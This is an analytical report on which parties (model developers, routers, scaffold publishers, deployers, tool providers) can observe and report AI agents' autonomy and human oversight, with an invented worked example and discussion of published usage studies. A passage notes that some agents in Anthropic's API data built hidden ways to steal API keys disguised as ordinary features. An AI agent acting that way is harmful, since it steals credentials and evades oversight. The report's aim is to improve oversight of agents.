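# Who Can Report What AI Agents Do: Coverage Gaps from Open-Weight Models and Third-Party Scaffolds

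## How an agent is put together and what each party can see

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps towards a goal. For example, an agent told to fix a bug in a program reads the relevant files, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, with little or no further help. Companies now sell agents for programming, web browsing, customer service and office administration. Several organisations usually supply the parts of a single agent, and each holds different records of what the agent does. A government would therefore learn different things depending on which organisation it required to report.

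In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" agents are used. They argue that regulators need this information to judge whether existing rules work, revise them where necessary, and hold the right people accountable. Tests before release cannot supply it because customers later connect the model to new tools, retrain it on their own data and change its instructions. As a result, two agents built on the same model may behave quite differently.

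### The parts and the parties

An agent is built around a language model, a program trained to continue text. The model can only produce text, so to open a file or send an email, it must write a request for other software to carry out. This software, called the scaffold, runs the model in a loop and gives it prompts, memory, tools and permissions.

In a typical loop, the scaffold sends the model the goal, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a transcript of what has happened so far. The model responds by either addressing the user or requesting a tool. This exchange is one model call. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it (one tool call), adds the result to the transcript and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a final answer or a person intervenes. All the model calls and tool calls in one run make up a session.

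Different parties can make the model and the scaffold. Chan and colleagues use "developer" for anyone who builds part of the system, but for reporting it helps to separate the model developer, which trained the model, from the scaffold publisher, which wrote the software around it. When one company does both, the result is a first-party product, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that most ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Apart from the companies that train those models and some Chinese developers, the agents' makers relied on someone else's model.

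Models also differ in who can run them. A closed model stays on servers controlled by its developer or a partner company, and customers reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. A deployer can self-host such a model, running it on hardware the deployer owns or rents, or buy access from an inference host, a company that charges for running models, often open-weight ones from other developers. Either way, requests need not reach the organisation that trained the model.

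Many customers reach developers and hosts through a router, a service that passes requests from many customers to many models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied the traffic of one large router, OpenRouter, which then offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers.

The deployer is the organisation or person that runs the agent. For Chan and colleagues, the typical deployer is a company that runs a system and serves it to users, as Microsoft does when it builds OpenAI's models into its products. They treat people who run agents for themselves separately, as decentralised deployments. Such a person is both deployer and user, and holds whatever records a separate deployer would have held. The agent also acts on systems run by other organisations, such as banks, flight-booking sites and code-hosting sites. Chan and colleagues call these organisations "tool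 or service providers" and use "compute providers" for hardware suppliers. They look to both groups for help when no company deploys the agent.

A deployer can in principle see all of an agent's inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to keep them. A tool provider sees only what concerns its own service. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on deployers. This approach is weaker when people run agents themselves. Chan notes in a blog post, also called *Visibility into AI Agents*, that users must then do the monitoring and logging themselves, and some may not.

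Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA (2026), describes a similar chain for companies there in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and warns that having so many actors can diffuse accountability. With HubSpot's Breeze, for example, which businesses use to configure their own agents, OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the business decides what the agent is for. Staufer and colleagues observe that HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model.

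### What a report on autonomy would contain

A regulator could ask for many facts about agents, but much of the recent measurement work concerns their autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It describes five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

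Autonomy in this sense is separate from capability. A simple agent that runs unwatched in the background has more autonomy than a very capable one that has to consult its user before every action. A model's test scores therefore don't show how autonomous an agent is, and a report on autonomy has to describe what people did as well as what the agent did.

Most obviously, a report would include how long an agent runs unattended. Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), timed its coding agent from when it started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Jellyfish Research, in *AI Agent Autonomy*, used a similar unit, a stretch of activity bounded by human input. Time is an imperfect measure, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so appears less autonomous. A report would also need to include how often people approve actions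 in advance and how often they interrupt. It would describe the actions themselves, such as reading files, running code or making payments, and how easily somebody could undo them. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can be moved, with one that sends outside parties emails that can't be taken back.

Of these quantities, an action and its reversibility are properties of a single tool call, so a party that holds only scattered calls can still try to count them. Running time and the number of interruptions are properties of a session, so a party cannot reliably compute them unless it can tell where one session ends and the next begins.

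### A worked example

In this invented example, a programmer runs a bug-fixing agent on a laptop for 50 minutes, using a free scaffold downloaded from the internet. The scaffold calls a closed model through a router for planning and difficult edits, and a small open-weight model on the laptop for repetitive work.

In the first 20 minutes, the scaffold makes 14 calls to the closed model, which lead to ten tool calls, one to fetch a bug report from a code-hosting site and nine to read files. The agent then asks for permission to change the code, and the programmer approves. From minute 20 to minute 35, the scaffold uses the local model, making 15 model calls and 12 tool calls (five edits and seven test runs). It then returns to the closed model and passes on the current state of the code, but not the history of the local work. Eleven more model calls lead to eight tool calls: four edits, two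 test runs, an upload of the new code, and a pull request (a proposal to merge that code into the project). The programmer approves the upload at minute 45. The next morning, a colleague reads the pull request on the code-hosting site and merges it.

That makes 40 model calls, 30 tool calls and two approvals. The table assumes that the closed model's developer keeps the text of the calls it receives.

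| Party | What it would record | What autonomy figure it could compute |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the closed model | The text of 25 model calls, of which 18 end in a tool request; no approvals | Share of tool calls that reach an outside service: 3 of 18 (17%). No reliable running time |
| Developer of the open-weight model | Nothing after the download | None |
| Router | Time, size and model for 25 requests, and which 18 ended in a tool request; no text | Share of requests that end in a tool request: 18 of 25 (72%). Two bursts of activity, of 20 and 15 minutes |
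| Scaffold publisher | A download; if the programmer has switched on usage reporting, perhaps running time, tool names and approvals | None without usage reporting; with it, possibly the same figures as the deployer |
| Deployer (the programmer) | 40 model calls, 30 tool calls, 2 approvals, start and finish times | Running time: 50 minutes. Longest stretch without human input: 25 minutes. Approvals: 2 for 30 tool calls (7%) |
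| Code-hosting site | 3 requests from the programmer's account, then the colleague's review and the merge | Share of pull requests that a person reviewed before merging: 1 of 1, if the site knows that an agent was involved |

The router's row is based on OpenRouter's published practice. OpenRouter stores metadata about each request, such as its response time and its length in tokens (the short units of text that models process). It keeps prompts and responses only if the customer opts in, with some exceptions for safety and legal reasons. Aubakirova and colleagues used this kind of metadata, which showed whether a request used tool-calling features but included none of the text. An OCaml library for the service, *openrouter_api*, also lists fields for the time, the calling application and the reason the response ended.

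The closed model's developer would not learn who the programmer is. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, a customer can attach an identifier for each of its users, but OpenRouter passes this on only as part of a hash, a scrambled code that conceals the original. If the customer attaches no identifiers, all its requests carry a single account-level identity. This hardly matters for one programmer on one account, but a firm that serves thousands of people through one account would look to the developer like a single user.

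The programmer has the fullest record, but it is incomplete. An agent's log lists its actions and the outputs of its tools, but as *AgentSpy* (2026) explains, it does not show what the programs started by the agent did. The nine test runs would appear as nine entries, even if one of them had downloaded software or contacted an unknown server. *AgentSpy* proposes to fill this gap by recording network traffic and system calls, the requests that running programs make to the operating system. Users of commercial products may see much less than the programmer. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of their 30 agents provided detailed action traces, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

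The code-hosting site has a different problem because the three requests arrive under the programmer's name. To know that software made them, the site needs an agent identifier. This is a signal attached to an agent's requests that shows an agent is acting and sometimes whose agent it is. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosure by default for 21 of the 30 agents, and six presented themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. Where coding agents leave recognisable marks, an outsider can count them across a whole site. Anthropic notes in a later study of its coding agent that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

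### Three kinds of coverage gap

A coverage gap is agent activity that a reporting duty would leave out or describe only in part. The table shows three kinds, caused by missing traffic, missing context and missing links between calls. Each kind distorts statistics differently, so correcting for one will not correct for another.

Missing traffic is activity that a party never receives. In the example, 15 of the 40 model calls and 12 of the 30 tool calls stay on the laptop. Any total that the closed model's developer publishes will be too low, and the direction of that error is certain. The effect on a percentage is harder to predict. If *f* is the fraction of tool calls that the developer misses, then

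error in the reported share = *f* × (share among calls received − share among calls missed).

The developer receives 18 tool calls, of which 2 (11%) run tests, and misses 12, of which 7 (58%) run tests. The true share of calls that run tests is 30%, and the error in the developer's figure is 0.4 × (11 − 58), or about −19 percentage points. Requests to the outside site are overstated instead, at 17% of the calls the developer receives but only 10% of all the agent's calls. These errors disappear only if the missing calls resemble the others, and there is little reason to expect that, because people choose what to run locally. Someone who runs calls locally to save money will do so for routine work, which makes the agent's work as a whole look more consequential to the developer than it is. Someone who wants secrecy will run sensitive work locally, which makes the whole look less consequential.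 Collecting more of the same traffic does not correct the error, because neither *f* nor the share among the missing calls appears in the developer's data.

When context is missing, a party receives the call but not the facts needed to interpret it. The developer in the example has the text of the request to upload the code, but not the programmer's approval, which was a keystroke on the laptop. The developer therefore counts the calls correctly but describes them wrongly. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of 63 public artifacts on agents, found that 40 clearly described the agent's use of tools and 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. It points out that a record of an agent calling an API does not show who authorised the call or whether anybody checked the result.

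The usual effect is to overstate autonomy, because human involvement that is missing from the data looks like no involvement. In the example, the developer would find approvals for 0 of 18 tool calls, while the programmer's log shows approvals for 2 of 30. Yet the colleague read all nine edits before the code entered the project, so by that standard humans reviewed every change. Of the parties in the table, only the code-hosting site is sure to have a record of that review. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation in its own data, where a human may later review the work of an agent that appears to act alone.

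An analyst can also make the opposite error, taking a message in a transcript as evidence of supervision when the person who sent it has since left. Analysts may overestimate harm because a payment in a test environment can look exactly like a real one, or underestimate it because a command with a harmless name may delete a customer's data. A party can estimate the size of these classification errors if it obtains the full context for a sample of cases, but it can't do this for traffic it never received.

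When links are missing, a party has the calls but cannot tell which of them belong to the same session. Anthropic says it has "no reliable way" to link calls into sessions for customers who reach its models through the API. A developer might look for calls whose transcripts overlap, since a scaffold normally resends the conversation each time, but this would fail if the scaffold shortened or summarised the transcript. A router with no text has even less information to work with. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, documents an optional identifier that OpenRouter uses to group related requests, but it works only if the caller supplies it.

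Despite this gap, the router can still report figures for single calls, such as the 72% of requests it handled that ended in a tool request, but its figures for sessions become unreliable. Suppose it treats any silence of more than ten minutes as the end of a session. It would record two runs of 20 and 15 minutes instead of one run of 50, and so report too many sessions and too little autonomy. If the programmer then started another agent on the same account at minute 40, and it ran until minute 90, the router would join it to the second run and record a 55-minute run that never took place. Both errors are more likely when agents start other agents to share the work.

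A party that cannot identify sessions also has to sample individual calls, so agents that make many calls dominate its averages. Suppose that on the same day nine other people each run a small agent that makes two tool calls, and they approve both. Nine of the ten agents, or 90%, then had a person approving every action, but people approved only 20 of the 48 tool calls, or 42%. The 90% figure measures how people typically use agents, and the 42% figure measures how much agent activity people approve in advance. A party that cannot link calls to each other can calculate only the 42% figure.

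## The case for reporting by model developers

A government that wants figures on agents soon has good reason to start with the companies that train the models, because there are few of them and each serves many customers. Three companies supply the models behind most of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index, so three reports could describe activity in many firms' products. Anthropic, for example, receives agent traffic from thousands of customers through its API. A regulator that approached those customers one by one would get records in many different formats, if the customers kept any.

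Besides counting tool calls, the developer can often judge what they were for, because each request normally includes the conversation so far. For example, the surrounding text usually shows whether an agent that deletes files is clearing out temporary data, which is routine, or working on a company's live database, which is alarming.

Nobody could read millions of such requests, so developers have a model read them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the company's tool for this, Anthropic Insights. Researchers write a fixed set of questions, such as what task the user is working on, and Claude answers them for every conversation in a sample. The tool tallies the multiple-choice answers and groups similar open-ended answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster. The tool then drops any cluster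 with too few conversations or accounts, and the researchers see only descriptions and counts.

One objection to reporting by developers is that it would expose customers' private work. Anthropic tested this by giving the output of three studies to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who tried for two weeks to identify users and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. The test covered only consumer accounts, and a business may worry more about its trade secrets than about its employees' names.

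Regular reports would probably take a developer little extra work, because much of the system they need already runs continuously. The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, replaced the earlier seven-day samples with a small daily sample (Anthropic, 2026).

Developers publish such figures voluntarily, and they can stop publishing them or change the definitions at any time. Anthropic rated autonomy on a scale of 1 to 10 in February 2026 and on a scale of 1 to 5 in June, so even one company's reports don't form a consistent series. A legal duty could fix the definitions and the dates, and could also change who chooses the questions. Anthropic (2026) concedes that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the company's questions rather than those of independent researchers. In its pilot scheme for opening its data to outsiders, teams from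 Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, put their own questions to about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic could review their write-ups only for privacy, misuse, confidentiality and accuracy. A regulator could work in a similar way, although Anthropic found that the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time.

### Anthropic's autonomy study

The February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* is the fullest example of what a developer can report. Anthropic used data from its public API and from Claude Code. The API data cover many customers' agents, but only as separate tool calls. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish because it runs the whole product, but people use that product overwhelmingly for software engineering. No figure in the study covers both a wide range of agents and whole sessions. The running times describe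 one coding product, and the figures on irreversible actions describe isolated tool calls.

In Claude Code, the median turn (the work between human inputs) lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also gaining trust and attempting more ambitious work while the product itself improved.

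The figure then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests it may have fallen because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work. A regulator tracking this figure would need to allow for such changes, because an influx of beginners can lower it even if no existing user gives the agent less freedom.

Anthropic also measured how people supervise the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking for any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that, as people gain experience, they stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. Some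 of the change may come from people adjusting the settings, since Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default. Either statistic would mislead if published alone, because readers could infer from the approval figures that oversight is fading, or from the interruption figures that it is getting stricter.

Claude Code also paused on its own to ask for clarification. On complex tasks, it did so more often than users interrupted it, and it paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

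Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API and had Claude assess each one from its context. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, with the share falling from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering.

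With almost a million calls, chance variation in the sample would shift the 73% figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Classification errors matter much more. Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand and found that labels of no human involvement were nearly always right, but that Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none. A transcript can contain someone's words without that person steering the agent, as when an agent moderates users' posts on a website. Because most errors overstate human involvement, Anthropic describes its estimates of it as upper bounds. It also calls 80% an upper limit on the share of calls with direct human oversight. The true share could be well below that, since the 80% includes agents whose only safeguard is restricted permissions, which work without anyone watching.

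These limits apply only to involvement that is visible in the text Claude read. Later human review may not appear there, so 73% is an upper limit on visible involvement, and the total could be higher or lower.

### What the API data leave out

The lack of sessions makes success rates, as well as running times, harder to interpret. For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) sampled one million API records and one million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, in November 2025. Each API record was a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. Claude judged 67% of the chat conversations successful, but only 49% of the API records. The researchers suggest that people in a conversation can clarify what they want and correct mistakes. The gap may also arise because a single exchange from a long job can show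 only an unfinished step. A developer that had to report success rates could not easily separate the two explanations.

The developer also cannot always tell real actions from tests. Anthropic does not know whether the financial trades that Claude orders take place, and it believes that many apparent data thefts are security evaluations. In the riskiest cluster it lists, ranked by average risk, agents built hidden ways to steal API keys and disguised them as ordinary software features. A criminal and a company testing its own defences could produce nearly identical transcripts. Several of the riskiest clusters appear to be tests, so the number of high-risk actions could rise because customers had become more careful and were running more tests.

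Rare uses are also missing, because Anthropic leaves clusters with too few tool calls or customers out of its published results. The main text of the February study does not give the thresholds, but in its 2025 Economic Index Anthropic required at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts for each cluster of user requests. It plans to raise the minimums substantially in future studies of the kind it ran with outside researchers. Under a rule like this, one company could run thousands of agents for an unusual and dangerous purpose without any published cluster describing them. The agents' calls would probably still count towards the overall percentages, because the analysis tool tallies multiple-choice answers separately. The developer could close this gap by describing small clusters to a regulator in confidence.

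A regulator would also have to treat the descriptions with care, because Anthropic warns that they sometimes overstate safety problems. This is partly because the instructions to Claude slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one in each, however trivial. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters. Such mistakes are hard to catch when privacy rules prevent anyone from reading the conversations.

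### Cloud resale and no-retention contracts

Customers can also buy access to a developer's models through a cloud company. Whether this traffic enters the developer's statistics depends on what the developer counts as its own API. The June Economic Index defines Anthropic's first-party API traffic as traffic "routed directly through Anthropic", which excludes requests that a cloud company handles on its own service. Appel and colleagues also used only first-party traffic. Even the first-party data may be incomplete, since Anthropic described the sample for its September 2025 report as covering "a large fraction" of such traffic.

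Anthropic describes the source of the February study's data only as its public API. This probably means direct traffic, as in its other studies, but Anthropic does not mention resale. The distinction between direct and resold traffic can also be unclear. Claude Platform on AWS, a version of the service on Amazon's cloud, follows the same data retention policy as Anthropic's own API, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. The policy covers how long Anthropic may keep the data, but not whether its researchers include them in their samples.

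Some customers buy directly from the developer but don't allow it to keep their data. Under a zero data retention agreement, Anthropic does not store prompts or responses after returning the response, except where it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse. It always keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are automated checks for breaches of its rules. These agreements can cover Claude Code when a business runs it with an API key, but they exclude some features an agent might use, such as code execution. Anthropic may also keep usage statistics if the customer switches on metrics logging.

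Anthropic does not say whether any of these studies include traffic under such agreements. Analyses that involve reading transcripts are very unlikely to include it, because a study of a past week normally needs stored text, and Appel and colleagues state that their work follows the company's retention policies and contracts. However, a company can keep times and counts without keeping the text. Anthropic says that its chart of the longest turns reflects all interactive use of Claude Code, which could include timings from customers whose transcripts it has deleted.

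Measurement is still possible under a no-retention agreement. Anthropic already runs safety classifiers on the text of these requests and keeps only the results. A developer could similarly record whether each tool call was reversible and then discard the text. Existing contracts may not allow developers to classify requests for statistics, but a law could require it. Resold traffic is harder to include because a developer cannot classify text that a cloud company never passes on.

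### What traffic other studies cover

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's main publication on agents in 2026, is about Codex, the company's agent for coding and other office work. It covers people on personal plans, people on Business and Enterprise plans, and OpenAI's own staff. Its charts leave out other types of plan. None of the three groups includes agents that other companies build on OpenAI's API, so the study has no counterpart to Anthropic's sample of API tool calls.

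Coverage also varies within the study. The estimates of task difficulty exclude businesses and come from 0.1% of personal accounts, chosen at random from those whose owners let OpenAI train models on their data. For brevity, the researchers call Codex agentic and ChatGPT conversational, but they note that in one week of June 2026 about 22% of exchanges in ChatGPT used at least one external tool, compared with 60% in Codex. A reporting duty that applied only to products sold as agents would miss the agents inside a chat service.

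The two companies also measure working time differently. Johnston and colleagues add up the time each of a person's agents is active in a day, so someone who runs several at once can exceed 24 hours. Among OpenAI's staff, the 99th percentile was about 71 hours a day. Anthropic's 45 minutes is the length of a single turn, and neither figure can be converted into the other.

Both companies leave out agents that run without a user present. Johnston and colleagues exclude non-interactive turns, such as those started by a batch script, from their measure of running time. Anthropic's February figures on turn length cover only interactive sessions, as does its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. Anthropic acknowledges there that non-interactive use is "a substantial share of activity". In these runs,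 another program may start the agent, perhaps overnight, and nobody is there to approve or interrupt its work.

This makes the published figures on autonomy least complete for the most autonomous uses of agents. The companies have a practical reason for the omission, because approval and interruption rates mean little when no one is watching the agent. But a government that only required developers to keep publishing their existing statistics would make the omission permanent.

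The table compares the traffic in each study.

| Study | Traffic covered | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues, January 2026 | One million Claude.ai conversations on Free, Pro and Max plans; one million first-party API records | Resold traffic; chats on business plans; links between API calls |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Interactive Claude Code sessions; 998,481 tool calls from the public API | Non-interactive Claude Code runs; links between API calls; resold traffic not mentioned |
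| Anthropic, June 2026 (Economic Index) | Chat, Claude Code, the office agent Cowork, and first-party API traffic | Resold traffic |
| Anthropic, June 2026 (expertise) | About 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions | Non-interactive runs; agents that customers build on the API |
| Johnston and colleagues, June 2026 | Codex and ChatGPT on personal, Business and Enterprise plans; OpenAI staff | Agents that customers build on the API; non-interactive turns, from running time |
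| Anthropic, August 2026 (outside researchers) | About 250,000 conversations per team, all from Free, Pro and Max plans | Team, Enterprise and API customers |

The outside researchers had the narrowest view, because for METR's study of Claude Code, Anthropic drew only on consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. Independent researchers have therefore had no access to the business traffic in which companies run agents of their own design. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that in research on jobs, the earlier evidence on agents came from individual AI companies' own data.

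### What a developer would miss about its own models

A well-drafted reporting duty could close several of these gaps. It could require developers to provide figures on non-interactive runs, describe small clusters confidentially, and label no-retention traffic before discarding the text. It could also cover developers' own employees, who are easy to overlook in a rule about customers and may use agents more intensively than anyone else. In one week of June 2026, nearly 29% of the OpenAI staff who used Codex ran five or more agents at once at some point, while about two-thirds of outside users never ran more than one.

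Even a cooperative developer would lack the text of requests that a cloud company handles alone, and could not reliably link API calls to records of later human checks.

The damage to a published figure depends on how much traffic is missing and how common the behaviour is. Suppose a developer can classify only 60% of the tool calls its models make, because the rest go through cloud companies or fall under no-retention agreements. The 60% is invented, since developers do not publish the real proportion. If *p* is the share of calls with some property among those the developer can classify, and *f* is the fraction it cannot classify, then

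(1 − *f*) × *p* ≤ true share ≤ (1 − *f*) × *p* + *f*.

Anthropic's figure of 73% for human involvement would put the true share between 44% and 84%. That range is wide, but people would be involved in a large share of calls whatever the missing traffic contained. The figure of 0.8% for irreversible actions would put the true share between 0.5% and 40%. The top of that range is implausible, but even a modest difference in the missing traffic could change the result. If 2.8% of the missing calls were irreversible, the true share would be 1.6%, twice the published figure.

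Banks, hospitals and other organisations with strict confidentiality rules are likely to want no-retention terms, or to buy through a cloud company they already use. Their agents may handle payments and medical records more often than the coding agents that make up much of Anthropic's sample. They may also require more human approval, which would make the published figures on oversight too low.

Checking a random sample of 1,000 missing calls would help settle the matter. About 28 would be irreversible if the rate were 2.8%, and about eight if the rate were the same as in the traffic the developer can classify. The developer could sample its no-retention traffic as requests arrived, but the cloud company or the customer would have to sample resold traffic.

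## The case for reporting by the firms that build or run agents

The firm that runs an agent's loop has, or could keep, much of the information that a model developer lacks. Its software sends every model call and receives every tool result, so its log can cover a whole session even if the session uses several models. The log is just as complete when calls go through a cloud company, or when a contract stops the model developer from keeping the text of the calls.

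Many customers use several models. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) analysed 380 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic from January 2024 to April 2026 and found that the average account used more than five models and that 70% of accounts used at least two providers. Some of these customers were probably replacing old models with new ones, not combining several in one session, and people who want to switch models have more reason to use a router. But some finished products also offer this choice. Nine of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined let customers select models from different providers.

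The scaffold also enforces the agent's permissions and passes its requests for approval to the user, so it can record what the agent was allowed to do, which actions somebody approved and when somebody interrupted. It can also record what started the run, which would help with the non-interactive runs that developers leave out of their statistics. On six of the business platforms in the index, an agent can start work when an email arrives or a database changes, and carry out the task with no human involvement. Software that responds to such a trigger can easily log it.

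*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can connect to, notes that there is little evidence about which environments agents can reach and whether anything constrains them there. Whoever sets up an agent decides both, and could report them without interpreting a transcript.

### Vendors, scaffold publishers and in-house builders

How much of this a firm could report depends on its role. Vendors of hosted products, such as the coding tool Cursor, are in the best position to report soon, because they hold records from many customers in a common format. But they can't see what happens in a customer's own systems. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. HubSpot could count the approvals, but it may not know whether a sales manager checks the agent's changes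 the next morning. Staufer and colleagues add that licensing terms may limit how much HubSpot can see of what its customers do with the product.

Publishers of open-source scaffolds may see nothing of what agents do, because other people run the code. AutoGen, a popular framework for building agents, can log each call to an agent with its input, output, time and cost. That log helps application developers find errors, but logging alone gives AutoGen's publisher no information. For each scaffold, a regulator would need to check whether telemetry (usage reporting) is on by default and whether it includes approvals and tool calls or only counts installations.

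Legally requiring scaffolds to send session logs to their publishers would be a poor solution, because it would give small volunteer projects large collections of other people's private data, and anyone who objected could remove the telemetry from their own copy of the code. Some publishers of open-source scaffolds can still see some agent activity because they also run the models. Seven of the 30 agents in the index have open-source scaffolds, and two of these, Codex and Gemini CLI, come from OpenAI and Google, which receive calls to their own models.

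Organisations that assemble agents for internal use can know the most about what those agents do. A bank that connects a model to its payment system knows whether a payment was real or part of a test, which Anthropic often could not tell from its API data. The bank also knows who had authority to approve the payment and whether an auditor later questioned it, though these facts may be in separate systems that nobody has had a reason to connect. These are also the agents that outsiders know least about. Staufer and colleagues excluded company-internal agents from their index, along with the frameworks that programmers use to build agents. They describe the systems inside leading AI companies as much more opaque than public products.

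A company can also change roles. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), so a reporting duty on model developers would now apply to Cursor's owner. Cursor's users still choose between models, and in November the company published a ranking that included models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A duty that covered only a developer's own models would miss every Cursor session that ran on Claude or Gemini, while one that covered the product would include them.

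### What agent vendors disclose

Vendors currently publish little that a regulator could use. Staufer and colleagues tried to fill in 45 fields about each of the 30 agents, using public documents, websites and demonstrations. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Safety information was much scarcer, with 135 of 240 fields empty. Business platforms lacked 66% of it, browser agents 60% and chat agents 44%. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents. Only four agents had a system card (a document describing tests and safeguards) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model.

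The researchers also gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. About a quarter replied, and four of the 30 made substantive comments. An empty field does not prove that a vendor has done no work, since the vendor may have kept its results internal or shared them privately with customers. But the low response suggests that voluntary requests would produce little information, and Staufer and colleagues conclude that policymakers may need structured requirements.

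Even a complete index would describe products, not how people use them. It can record that ChatGPT Agent asks the user before it completes a purchase, but not how many purchases users refused. Twenty of the agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but only the vendors or their customers could say how often anyone had used it. A reporting duty would have to draw on the vendors' own logs for usage figures.

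### What product data have shown

Cursor's records show what such logs can contain. Suproteem Sarkar, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, used data on tens of thousands of Cursor users to study the early effects of its agent. Schulz summarises the results for the company in *The productivity impact of coding agents*. Sarkar compared organisations that used Cursor before the agent's release with ones that did not use it during the study. After the agent became the default mode, the first group's rate of merged pull requests rose 39% relative to the trend in the second. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not change significantly. The organisations had chosen whether to use Cursor, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the increase.

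For a report on autonomy, the more useful finding is that more experienced people accepted the agent's edits more often. Each additional standard deviation of experience went with an acceptance rate about 6% higher, relative to the average. Schulz suggests that experienced programmers may give the agent better instructions or feel more confident in judging its code. The acceptance rate alone doesn't measure how closely people supervise the agent, because a careful reviewer who receives good code can have the same rate as a careless one who accepts everything.

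A later study, Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, followed 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026 and found that weekly messages per user rose by 44%. Messages asking for simple work increased by 22% and those asking for complex work by 68%, with the shift to harder tasks starting four to six weeks after better models arrived. Anthropic and OpenAI both had major releases during this period, and neither could have tracked the same companies' use of both developers' models. However, the study counts messages, and users may send more of them either to give the agent more work or to correct it more often.

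Cursor also publishes figures on how the length of a conversation relates to its result. In June 2026, about a third of one-turn conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five of those with 12 or more turns. Programmers merged 67% of the pull requests from the short conversations and 59% of those from the long ones. These figures imply that about 22% of the short conversations and at least 47% of the long ones ended in merged code. A developer with only unlinked API calls could not calculate either number. The difference does not prove that more human input improves the work, since people may quickly abandon attempts that start badly.

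Telemetry can also distinguish uses that look alike to outsiders. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* combines usage data with the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It reports cumulative increases in commits (saved changes to code) of 40% for autocomplete, 140% for interactive agents and 180% for autonomous agents. But the 180% increase in commits came with only a 50% increase in the number of projects, so counting commits would exaggerate how much more software people finished.

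Public traces would not replace these records. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market*, which counts the marks that coding agents leave in public code, calls Cursor the most under-measured of the major agents. Until 2026, only Cursor's background agents left such marks, and most of its activity took place in the editor. METR (2026) distinguishes aggregate figures, such as the roughly 4% of GitHub commits that Claude Code writes, from detailed transcripts like those Sarkar used.

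There is less evidence from outside programming. Yang and colleagues (2025) studied Comet, a web browser from the search company Perplexity with a built-in agent. According to *How are AI agents used?*, their main result was that people mostly use the agent in knowledge-intensive occupations. The paper also groups the study with research on Claude and ChatGPT that found more use in countries with higher GDP per person, and cautions that such studies concentrate on American platforms and may not represent the rest of the world.

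Comet also shows why a regulator would need to know a product's design before comparing vendors' figures. Staufer and colleagues found that users cannot easily intervene once Comet has started a task, while ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps. Comet's interruption rate might therefore be low because users have no easy way to interrupt it, and ChatGPT Agent's approval rate might be high because it asks often.

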